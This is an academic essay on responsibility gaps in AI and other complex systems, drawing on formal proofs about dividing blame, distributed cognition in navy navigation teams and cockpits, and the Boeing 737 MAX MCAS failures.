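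The posts carry different amounts of authority. The Qualified Person has the most, because a batch can't go on the market until they certify it. A design authority can block a change to the plant, but under ONR's guidance it can only recommend that the plant stop running. The nurse who oversees a triage model may be able to ignore its scores but can't rewrite its code, and may have no time to question each score when 40 patients are waiting.

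Assigning responsibility is harder when a competent integrator with real authority has asked sensible questions and harm still follows from a combination that nobody noticed. If integrators answer only for failing to take reasonable steps, as senior managers in British finance do, there may be nobody to blame. Making them answer for the harm anyway would turn them into crumple zones again, despite their authority.

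One response is to spread responsibility beyond the integrator. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that everyone who took part in the decision to delegate a task to the system is responsible, including the people who designed, approved and used it. They are responsible in this sense even for harm they couldn't foresee, and they are also blameworthy if the purpose of using the system didn't justify the risk. The hospital's managers could then not avoid responsibility by pointing to the nurse, nor could the manufacturer by pointing to its safety lead. But Porter's argument makes an exception to the knowledge condition, so responsibility no longer depends on the integrator's understanding.

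## The view that a gap remains, or that responsibility does not need understanding

Some writers think nobody can be fully responsible for what certain AI systems do, however people divide up the knowledge. Others think somebody can be responsible whether or not anyone understood the system. If people can be responsible for harm they could not have foreseen, it may be a mistake to look for the right person, group or office to understand an AI system.

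### An attempt to prove that gaps are unavoidable

Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that some systems must have a responsibility gap. They consider rules for dividing responsibility for each type of outcome among the people and AI agents involved. They require any such rule to meet four conditions:

- Everyone with a share helped to cause the outcome.
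- Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome beforehand, based on what they knew and what they were about to do.
- At least one share is substantial, meaning that it reaches some fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. In the paper's clinical example, a diagnostic agent informs an agent that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic agent.

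Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent does something outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how much uncertainty about the agent's beliefs remains for someone who knows the supervisor's beliefs. The least autonomous AI agent sets the figure for the whole loop. Their argument then has four steps:

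1. If a loop's autonomy is *A*, no member can give certain outcomes of the loop a probability above 1 − *A*, because those outcomes depend on actions that the member can't predict.
2. No member's share of responsibility can therefore exceed 1 − *A*.
3. Only the loop's *n* members caused these outcomes, so all the shares together come to at most *n* × (1 − *A*).
4. The shares must add up to one, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

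For one clinician and two AI agents, *n* is 3 and the threshold is 2/3. The first two rows below use the paper's invented figures, and the third shows a case above the threshold.

| Loop of three | Autonomy | Largest possible share | Largest possible total | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical agents | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | 0 |
| Financial trading agents | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | 0 |
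| More autonomous clinical agents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The AI agents also receive shares of responsibility. At an autonomy of 0.8, the clinician can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, and the two agents at most 0.4 between them. If only humans can be responsible, the clinician would have to bear all of it, and the conditions would conflict at any autonomy above zero.

The threshold also rises as the loop grows, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, because each new member can take another share. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which each additional person makes responsibility harder to assign. The theorem doesn't apply without a loop, so Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that designers stop AI agents from adapting to human reviewers within the same round of decisions.

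An autonomy of 0.8 is extreme. For an agent with ten possible actions, the paper counts an action as approved if the supervisor would choose it more than 5% of the time. To reach 0.8, each agent must spend at least 80% of its time on actions the clinician would hardly ever choose. Anyone who knowingly let such agents treat patients would be an obvious person to blame.

### Testing the proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that shares must add up to one because a rule that leaves some responsibility unassigned looks just like one that failed to find the responsible people. They also cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But that doctrine counts against their claim, because the shares of three such defendants would add up to three. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* likewise denies that giving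 one person more responsibility leaves less for the others. It holds that the user of an AI agent and the company that supplied it can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

If responsibility can't be divided like a pie, it also makes no sense to say that someone with 20% foresight can bear at most 20% of the responsibility. A person might instead be wholly responsible or not responsible at all, depending on whether they could have foreseen the harm clearly enough.

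The threshold rises if a rule may leave even a small part of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that it becomes 1 − *g*/*n* if the rule has to assign only a fraction *g*. For a loop of three, requiring the rule to assign only half of the responsibility raises the threshold from 0.667 to 0.833, so the loop with an autonomy of 0.8 would pass. Thompson had already conceded that a harm may be larger than everyone's due share of blame.

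The proof also counts only what each member could foresee alone. Suppose each of three people holds a secret number, 0 or 1, picked at random, and a patient is harmed if the total is odd. Each person alone would put the probability of harm at 50%, but the three have distributed knowledge of whether it will happen and could find out by comparing numbers.

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider limiting the group's responsibility by its foresight, which they define as the best member's foresight plus an unspecified bonus for sharing information. They state that the gap returns at some higher level of autonomy, but give no formula for that level. If sharing makes the outcome certain, as in this example, foresight no longer limits the group's responsibility. They also accept that assigning responsibility to coalitions might close the gap, and leave this to later work. So even if their proof were sound,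 it would not count against people who hold groups responsible.

The proof fails at its first step. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that at an autonomy of 0.8, a member's knowledge removes at most 20% of the uncertainty about the outcome. They conclude that the member can give the outcome a probability of at most 20%, which doesn't follow. If 99% of a clinic's patients recover, and the loop makes only a small difference to their chances, the clinician can predict a recovery with about 99% confidence without knowing anything about the agents.

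A case with more even odds is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose about half the patients recover, and each member of the loop slightly changes the odds. Each member can then assign either outcome a probability of about 50%, so each can take a third of the responsibility for it. All four conditions hold at an autonomy of 0.8, as long as a third counts as substantial. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga use a limit on foresight that includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but omit that term from the main proof.

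With rare harms, the foresight condition itself creates a responsibility gap, even when no AI is involved. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The shooter could have given that death a probability of only one in six, so under the condition would bear at most a sixth of the responsibility for it, and nobody would bear the rest.

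Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems on a computer and found no exceptions to the theorem. But they classified the systems with the theorem's own formulas, so this test could not have revealed a mistake in those formulas. They describe it as a test of internal consistency only.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that in a loop of very autonomous agents, there may be no member who can predict an outcome much better than someone who knows only how often it usually occurs. This is close to Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning, and better understanding would help with it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency can't remove the gap at a fixed level of autonomy, but by their own definition an agent becomes less autonomous when its supervisor's beliefs carry more information about the agent's beliefs.

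### Voids and fragmentation

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, prove a different result, which depends neither on AI nor on numerical shares. They hold people responsible for a feature of an outcome if:

- they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong;
- what they did was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for that feature;
- they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

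A responsibility void occurs when nobody is responsible for some feature of an outcome. For example, suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, so each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they guess differently. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a choice that made it less likely.

Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The candidates tie, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favor. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, and the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man, but only the chair is responsible for both.

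Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can never produce a void or fragmentation, it has a dictator, a person who can bring about any of the outcomes alone. So if people share power, some combination of their choices will produce a void or fragmentation, though perhaps rarely.

The theorem defines a dictator by power over the outcome, and a person who understands everything about an AI system may have very little power, so the theorem doesn't clearly support putting one person in charge. It also leaves fragmentation as an acceptable alternative. In the invented hospital, the designer could answer for the rule about missing readings, the tester for using unusually complete records, and the hospital's managers for buying the model. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, although they warn that it invites arguments about who owes more.

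But they assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge of the situation. The greater danger for divided understanding is what they call an epistemic void, in which everyone has a false but justified belief and so sees no reason to act differently. The crowded nights would be an epistemic void if the designer had good reason to think readings rarely go missing, and the nurse had good reason to think the model could work without them. There would be no void if the designer had been careless. Braham and van Hees had earlier thought the conditions for such voids too unusual to worry about, but they now find that argument unconvincing except in the case of committees.

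They also deny a void when three reviewers approve a model that all of them think unsafe, because each reviewer could have voted against a premise they believed to stop the release. This is an uncomfortable solution for a safety review, because a company needs its reviewers' honest findings. It would be better to let the reviewers object to the result.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for a harm. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, illustrate this with three factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The factories decide in turn whether to dump their pollutant, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived.

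Suppose the first factory holds back and the other two dump. The third factory couldn't have saved the fish, because the second had already killed them. The second couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because the third might have dumped anyway. But if the second factory had held back, the third would have been responsible for any deaths. The second factory is therefore responsible for the gap, and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If the first factory also dumps, it is third-order responsible, because it could have made sure that somebody was responsible at a lower order.

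Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* agents acts once, in a known order, and the harm occurs, then somebody is responsible for it at order *n* or lower. In their example, nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned it to anyone, so the chair is second-order responsible. Similarly, a hospital might be responsible for the lack of an integrator if it never gave anyone the job of checking how a triage model fits its wards.

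But the third factory is not responsible at any order, even though it dumped as much poison as the second. The proof also requires everyone to know what the others have already done. The designer, the tester and the nurse don't know this about each other, and members of a loop act more than once.

People can close some responsibility gaps by deciding in a better order. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a dance team that must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour to an opening ceremony. If Ann, Bob and Charles all choose their costumes at once, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and is solely responsible if she doesn't. Like a good integrator, she can see what the others have done and has the power to act on it.

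No order of decisions helps in the case of a prisoner on death row who needs the support of both a clemency board and a governor. If the board refuses, neither could have guaranteed a reprieve alone. Combining powers sometimes helps. Mohsen and Naumov show this with a version of their lakes example in which each of three factories can reach only two of the three lakes, and two loads of waste kill the fish in a lake. One company can always prevent harm if it controls the last two factories to decide, but not if it controls the first two.

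### Responsible without having understood

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2024) treats the driver as a prime example of strict moral answerability. "Strict" means what it does in law, where people can be responsible for some acts without intending them or being careless.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* applies this idea to people who deploy AI agents. Suppose the research leader has given her AI secretary sensible instructions and reviewed its work, but it exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The colleague can demand an answer, and the leader must give one. She might:

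- deny that the agent caused the harm;
- show that her role did not require her to guard against harm of that kind;
- justify what the agent did;
- admit that something went wrong but give an excuse;
- acknowledge the harm and apologize.

She may deserve blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Strict answerability therefore guarantees that the colleague gets a response, but there may still be nobody to blame.

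The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when harm is unforeseeable. The paper adopts Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader had no opportunity to stop this particular disclosure, but she had an earlier one to take precautions against disclosures in general. The reply works well when she could have guessed what kind of harm to expect. It is weaker for a new kind of harm, because she wouldn't have known what precautions to take.

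The paper says that the leader still owes an answer even if she can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. But she may then have little to offer except an apology, and the colleague may have wanted an explanation. Strict answerability still requires understanding, because the leader is supposed to set out the reasons the agent should follow, inspect what it does and revise her instructions. If she can't oversee the system in this way, she shouldn't deploy it. She can be responsible for a particular failure she didn't understand, but she still has to learn enough to take precautions.

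The paper also sets aside cases in which several people share the oversight, AI agents interact with each other, or the responsible party is an institution. It therefore doesn't yet show who must answer for a loop like the one in the clinic, or for the triage model.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does. But he argues that the computing professionals who build the system must still take responsibility for its actions, because of a special connection between their agency and the system. He calls this connection moral entanglement.

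His comparison is with parents whose young child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologize, check on the cousin and help clean up, even though they did nothing wrong. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three ways to take responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The parents can assume and fulfil obligations without accepting fault.

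Entanglement does not have to be divided into shares, since two parents can both owe an apology for what their child did. It is harder to apply to a system with 200 developers, because each could wait for another to step forward, whereas a child usually has one or two parents, who know who they are. Someone who wrote a minor part of the code also seems much less entangled than someone who designed the whole system.

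Goetze explains that strict liability in law often covers hazardous materials and explosives, and in some cases damage by livestock. Matteo Santoro and colleagues proposed using it for autonomous systems, which, like livestock, act without constant human direction. Goetze thinks this may be good policy, but objects that it "solves the wrong problem" because it leaves open how to judge the liable person morally.

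| | Who is responsible | What they owe | Does it include blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict moral answerability | The person who deploys the system | An answer to those with standing to ask | Only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened |
| Moral entanglement | The professionals who develop it | To take responsibility, for example by apologizing and making repairs | No |
| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, such as the owner or developer | Usually compensation | No |

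All three could apply in the invented hospital even though nobody there understood the danger of crowded nights. A manager could explain to an injured patient's family why the hospital bought the model, the designer could apologize and correct the rule for missing readings, and the manufacturer could pay. Whether anyone deserved blame would still depend on who should have known about the danger.

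Strict responsibility also achieves only part of the prevention that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want from the tracing condition. A manufacturer that must pay for every injury has a strong motive to find out how often readings go missing, but it can prevent the injuries only if someone there thinks to ask the nurses.

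## Whether a team can understand together what no member sees whole

Some teams have routines that bring separate facts together, so they don't depend on anyone thinking to ask the right question. On a large ship, the navigators each handle a small piece of information, and every few minutes they work out the ship's position between them. If such a team can do the work of understanding without any member grasping the whole, perhaps the people who build and run an AI system can too.

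### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins began studying navigation teams on US Navy ships in 1984. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the team and its instruments as one thinking system. He argues that the way a group is organized can give it mental abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing its members.

His main example is a helicopter transport ship that he calls the *Palau*. As Charles Bazerman describes the work in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of separate reviews of the book, up to ten people find the ship's position near land, usually every three minutes:

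1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look through telescopic sights and measure the directions, or bearings, of three landmarks.
2. They report the bearings by intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship should be where the lines cross.
4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team compares the position with readings from radar and other instruments.
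5. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, interpret the results and give orders for steering.

Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third provides a check. If a sailor misreads the bearing of a landmark three nautical miles away by one degree, the line on the chart will miss the ship's true position by about 97 metres. Two lines alone would still cross at a point, but in the wrong place. Three lines form a small triangle, which normally grows when one of them is wrong, so the plotter can see that there is an error without knowing what it is.

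The sailor at the sight only has to find a landmark and report three digits at the right moment. In a passage that Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins writes that each step is "trivial" for the person who performs it, but that the steps, done in the right order, amount to computing the ship's position.

### Catching each other's mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors, but that their members caught and corrected virtually all of them. They name four things that people need in order to catch an error:

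- **Access:** they can see or hear the error, or some sign of it.
- **Knowledge:** they know how the work is done or what result to expect.
- **Attention:** they are watching, and have time to compare what they see with what they expect.
- **Perspective:** they think about the work in a way that makes this kind of error noticeable.

To the sailors at the sights, a bearing may be just three digits to read out, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction and so may notice when a bearing is impossible.

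Access and knowledge usually go together on a ship because of how sailors' careers develop. Novices collect readings before they move on to processing them, so a senior sailor who receives an error has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins point out that this arrangement isn't necessary and doesn't seem to be deliberate.

In one of their examples, a novice had to say how far west the ship could continue from noon if it had to be back in harbour by 4 p.m. He measured four hours' travel from the harbour and marked that point on the chart. If the ship was one hour out at noon, it would have reached his mark at 3 p.m. and returned at 7 p.m. He should have taken the four hours available, subtracted the one needed to return from the noon position, and halved the remaining three. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw the mistake at once.

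Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches the people who do. The evaluator resembles an integrator with expert knowledge. If that person did calculations instead, they might prevent some errors that an evaluator can only catch afterwards. A mariner commenting in the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* recognized Hutchins's account from experience on ships' bridges between 1972 and 1987, but added that a separate team plotted the position by radar as a check.

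Both sides can use this study. Bazerman notes that nobody on the *Palau* is aware of everything happening at any one moment, which supports the view that a team can do what no member could do alone. But he also says senior members may understand everybody's work and how it fits together. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, seniors can take over junior tasks when necessary. For most of a voyage, when the ship is away from land, one person does all the navigation.

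Near land, the team therefore divides mainly labour and attention. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier study by Hutchins, attributes the team's reliability to a large overlap in what its members know. The invented hospital has almost no such overlap, because the designer has never worked as a nurse and the nurse has never written software. So although the ship is good evidence that nobody has to see everything at once, it is weak evidence that a team can manage without anyone who understands the whole job.

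Each error on the ship needs one person who can both see and recognize it, but different people can do this for different errors. This suggests a compromise in which a team might be safe if each place where one person's work depends on another's has somebody who understands it, even if nobody understands them all.

### When the equipment failed

The best evidence that a team can understand something together comes from *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991), which describes a large ship that lost an important piece of navigation equipment while entering a harbour. The crew could no longer find the ship's position in the usual way. They tried, rather chaotically, various ways of doing the calculations and dividing them up, then settled into a stable new arrangement of the kind one would hope a designer could produce.

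Nobody had designed all of it, though. Some changes came from conscious thought, but the new division of mental work came mostly from individuals adjusting to what their own task seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any participant did, although the participants may have recognized and learned it afterwards.

The crew coped with a change that no member had fully worked out, but understanding a change requires being able to predict its effects. People crossing a lawn can wear an efficient path into it without anyone having worked out the route, and we wouldn't say that they jointly understood geometry. The crew could also try one arrangement after another because they could soon see on the chart whether the lines met, whereas a hospital that learned about its triage model by trial and error would be experimenting on patients.

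### When more communication makes a group worse

Hutchins used computer simulations to test whether a team understands more when its members communicate more, and found that this was not always so. He simulated small communities of neural networks, each searching for an interpretation that fitted its evidence, and varied how strongly the networks influenced each other.

Hutchins explains why in passages from his book reposted as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020). When the networks influenced each other more strongly, they quickly converged in groups on whichever interpretations were available, and then new evidence changed those interpretations only a little. Networks that communicated less were more likely to reach different interpretations, provided they differed in their starting points, access to evidence or assumptions about what goes with what.

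These were simple artificial networks, so the result shows what can happen in a group, but not how often it happens among people. Hutchins also cites a 1982 experiment by Buckhout in which people who had witnessed a crime described the suspect. Groups gave more complete descriptions than individuals did, but included significantly more false details.

Too little communication is also a problem. In another passage, reposted as *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins considers a group in which one member decides for everybody without hearing the others. The group may have explored more possibilities than one person would, but this doesn't help if nobody brings the different interpretations together.

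An integrator could avoid both problems by asking specialists for separate written judgements before they discuss the system. The designer, the tester and the nurse would then be less likely to adopt the first confident opinion they heard, and the integrator could still compare their answers. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment on AI agents also gives a reason not to rely on discussion alone, because group chat did not reliably make the sepsis programs safer.

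### How a cockpit remembers

A team can also use instruments and documents to do some of its mental work. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes two pilots preparing to land an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. As the aircraft slows, they must extend its slats and flaps, movable parts that help the wings produce enough lift at low speed. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

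About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying finds the card for the plane's weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in and 177 knots with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides the markers on the edge of their own speed dial to those speeds. They later compare the two dials with each other and with the card.

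From then on the pilots don't need to remember the numbers, because they can see when the needle is getting close to a marker. Hutchins says the markers are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers, not an improvement to the pilots' own memories. Pilots can also use one marker in a way its designers never planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points anywhere at it, the aircraft is within about five knots of the target speed.

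Comparing the dials wouldn't reveal that the pilots had chosen the wrong card, since both dials would show the same wrong speeds. But the card also shows the weight it is for, and a display a few inches above where pilots usually put the card shows the aircraft's actual weight. This arrangement makes an important mistake easy to find, but only if someone compares the two weights.

This is good evidence that a team of people and instruments can remember something, but remembering is easier to share than understanding. If ice changed the shape of the wings, the usual speeds on the card might be too low, and the pilots would have to know why an aircraft needs a minimum speed to realize this. Similarly, a manual for the triage model could contain the rule about missing readings without anyone understanding what the rule means on a crowded night.

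### Whether only people know things

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that people and instruments can do mental work together, but thinks that only people know anything. Blomberg explains that Giere would locate knowledge of the ship's position in the plotter's head, and perhaps in one or two others, but not on the chart or across the whole team.

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, describes a long-married couple trying to recall a show they had seen on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. Neither could name it at first. One of them remembered that John Hanson was in it, and the other then came up with the title, *Desert Song*. They found the title together, but both ended up knowing it, so Giere could accept the example without saying that the couple knew anything as a unit.

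In *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen objects that Giere's version of distributed cognition still has all the marks of individual cognition. Giere replies in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific thinking centres on humans even though it extends beyond them.

Blomberg doubts that the ship's team is one thinker. One possible test is whether the parts of a system exchange much more information with each other than with the outside world. The team doesn't clearly pass, because the telephone circuit between the sailors at the sights and the bridge carries little more than landmark names and numbers. Blomberg thinks one would have to show that the team is an agent in its own right, and tentatively suggests looking for information that plays a part in the team's work but means nothing to any member. Such information is hard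 to find on the ship, where some sailor reads or hears every number. If automatic tests blocked a faulty AI model without anybody reading the results, those results would be a better candidate.

Giere's view explains ordinary navigation and shows what is missing in the invented hospital. On the ship, somebody ends up knowing what the separate readings show and can warn the captain. In the hospital, the nurse receives the model's score but not the reason to distrust it. The breakdown is harder for Giere to explain, since nobody knew the solution when the crew first began to use it. He could say that the crew adapted successfully before anyone knew how. That seems plausible, but it means that a team can sometimes act well without the knowledge that the tracing condition requires of one person.

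### Who answers for people and their instruments

If thinking can be spread across people and instruments, perhaps responsibility can be too. The anthropologist Allan Hanson argues that when a person and a tool act together, the combination is responsible. He points out that we punish reckless drivers by suspending their licences, which breaks up the combination of driver and car.

Heersmink replies that only the driver suffers from this, since a car doesn't care whether anyone uses it. Instruments also have no intentions, and threats of punishment don't affect them. Heersmink thinks a person and a thoroughly familiar tool, such as a blind man and his cane, can form a single agent, but he holds only the person responsible for what that agent does. He thinks at least some larger systems, and perhaps most, are not agents, because no one person controls them. But a whole group of people can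 still be responsible, for example if engineers discuss whether to release a potentially dangerous air-control system and it then causes harm.

Heersmink applies this to a ship that hits a rock because of a wrong reading. If a sailor failed to calibrate the sighting device, the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility, depending on navy policy. If the device malfunctioned, he thinks it reasonable to hold none of them responsible, because the accident was beyond human control.

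The second verdict is too quick, because a faulty device would normally make the plotter's triangle larger, and the team also has depth and radar readings to compare. The crew could be at fault for ignoring signs of the malfunction, even if nobody could have prevented it. Members of a well-organized team have more chances to notice a mistake, so they have less excuse for missing it. Heersmink's verdict fits better when nobody sees such signs, as with the nurse who sees only a reassuring score.

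### How AI development compares

Five features of the navigation team help it work without anyone following everything. AI development has some of them, to an extent that will vary between companies.

| Feature | Navigation team | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Known theory of the task | Geometry shows how correct bearings should fit together | Mostly missing: developers can't generally work out from a model's design how it will behave in a new setting |
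| Overlapping skills | Seniors have done the junior jobs | Partly present: engineers may know each other's work, but few know a nurse's or a regulator's |
| Quick feedback | A bad bearing can show up on the chart within minutes | Partly present: automated tests can be quick, but harm to users may take months to notice |
| Stable division of labour | Navy rules and standard training fix the roles | Often missing: models, tools and uses change, and people's tasks change with them |
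| Shared location | Most of the team can see or hear each other's work | Partly present: colleagues may share an office or online workspace, but customers usually don't |

The lack of a theory is probably the most serious difference. The plotter can use geometry to recognize a bad position, but a tester who sees an unusual output from an AI model may not know whether it is a fault. In his review of Hutchins's book, Bruno Latour anticipates a related objection, that sailors only apply routine knowledge produced by great scientists and mapmakers. He answers that discoveries also come from whole communities and their instruments. Even if he is right, scientific communities can take years to correct a mistake, and a developer may have only weeks before a release.

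Nobody catches the crowded-night failure because too few skills overlap. The nurse can see the wrong scores, but only the designer, who doesn't see them, has the knowledge to recognize them as wrong. A manufacturer could make such failures easier to catch by having its designers spend time on wards, or by appointing an evaluator who understands both the software and nursing. This would be harder for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

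The members of a navigation team also share an overall goal, and Blomberg notes that Hutchins's approach seems to suit highly structured systems with such a goal. A single AI developer might be a system of this kind, but the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator have different goals, so evidence from the ship applies less well to the whole supply chain.

A better test would be to observe teams at an AI developer through several releases, as Hutchins observed navigators. The researchers would record each error, who caught it, and whether that person had the access, knowledge, attention and perspective to do so. They would also need to test understanding directly. Before a release, they could ask each member separately to predict how the model would behave in changed conditions, such as a ward where most blood pressure readings were missing. The team would then answer the same questions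 using its normal procedures, and the researchers would run the model to see who was right. Many of the questions should require facts from two or more specialists.

If teams reliably gave correct answers that none of their members had given alone, that would be strong evidence that a team can do the work of understanding. If the only teams that did well had a member who could already answer most of the questions, that would support the single-understander view. The researchers should also ask afterwards whether anyone could explain each correct answer. If someone usually could, Giere's view would fit, because the team's work would have ended in individual knowledge. If no one could, the developer would be more like the crew after the breakdown, which had a procedure that worked before anyone understood it.

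## How knowledge was divided before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program that relied on one sensor at a time, without checking its readings against another's. When the sensor gave false readings, the program pushed the aircraft's nose down. This contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

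Two investigations show in unusual detail who knew what. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the flight controls. Its experts came from NASA, the FAA and nine other authorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on internal emails and interviews with senior managers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is more critical of Boeing's motives.

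### What the software did

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

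Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

At first, MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS activate at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a mistaken activation within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a rate of 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in that time and reach the full 2.5 degrees after about nine seconds. MCAS could then activate again.

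Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

### Who knew what

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check, on its behalf, that a design meets the rules. These delegated certifiers are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, not Boeing's.

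| Who | What they knew or noticed | What they lacked or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots and design engineers | In 2012 a pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation, with a "catastrophic" result | Boeing put this in six internal documents but apparently never told the FAA |
| Safety analysts | MCAS might activate by mistake | They did not test this together with the other alarms a bad sensor would set off |
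| Delegated certifiers | At least four handled or received documents describing the slow response | The committee found no sign that they told the FAA |
| Chief project engineer | He approved MCAS and its redesign | He did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or about the slow response |
| FAA specialists | Some knew about MCAS, and some saw the expanded version in test flights | Their documents did not make clear how it worked or how far it could move the stabilizer |
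| Airlines | Southwest received two slides on the earlier version in 2014 | The slides came before the redesign, and pilots did not get the information |
| Crews | Pilots had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer | Most had never heard of MCAS |

More knowledge was lost after the aircraft entered service. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor that a mechanic later installed on the Lion Air aircraft. An alert comparing the two sensors might have exposed the fault, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and prepared a notice for airlines, but never sent it.

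On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had also activated by mistake. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

Boeing's technical pilots were also responsible for what crews learned from the manuals. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the redesign, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

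### Whether nobody had the whole picture

The strongest evidence that nobody understood the whole comes from Michael Teal, the chief project engineer. He told the House Committee that he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification. No engineers reported to him directly, and he said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." Yet he had approved MCAS without knowing three basic facts about it.

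The FAA also lacked a complete account of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about the system was fragmented and had gone to "disconnected groups" within the certification process. Many of Boeing's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. Some were never updated for the redesign, and nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function.

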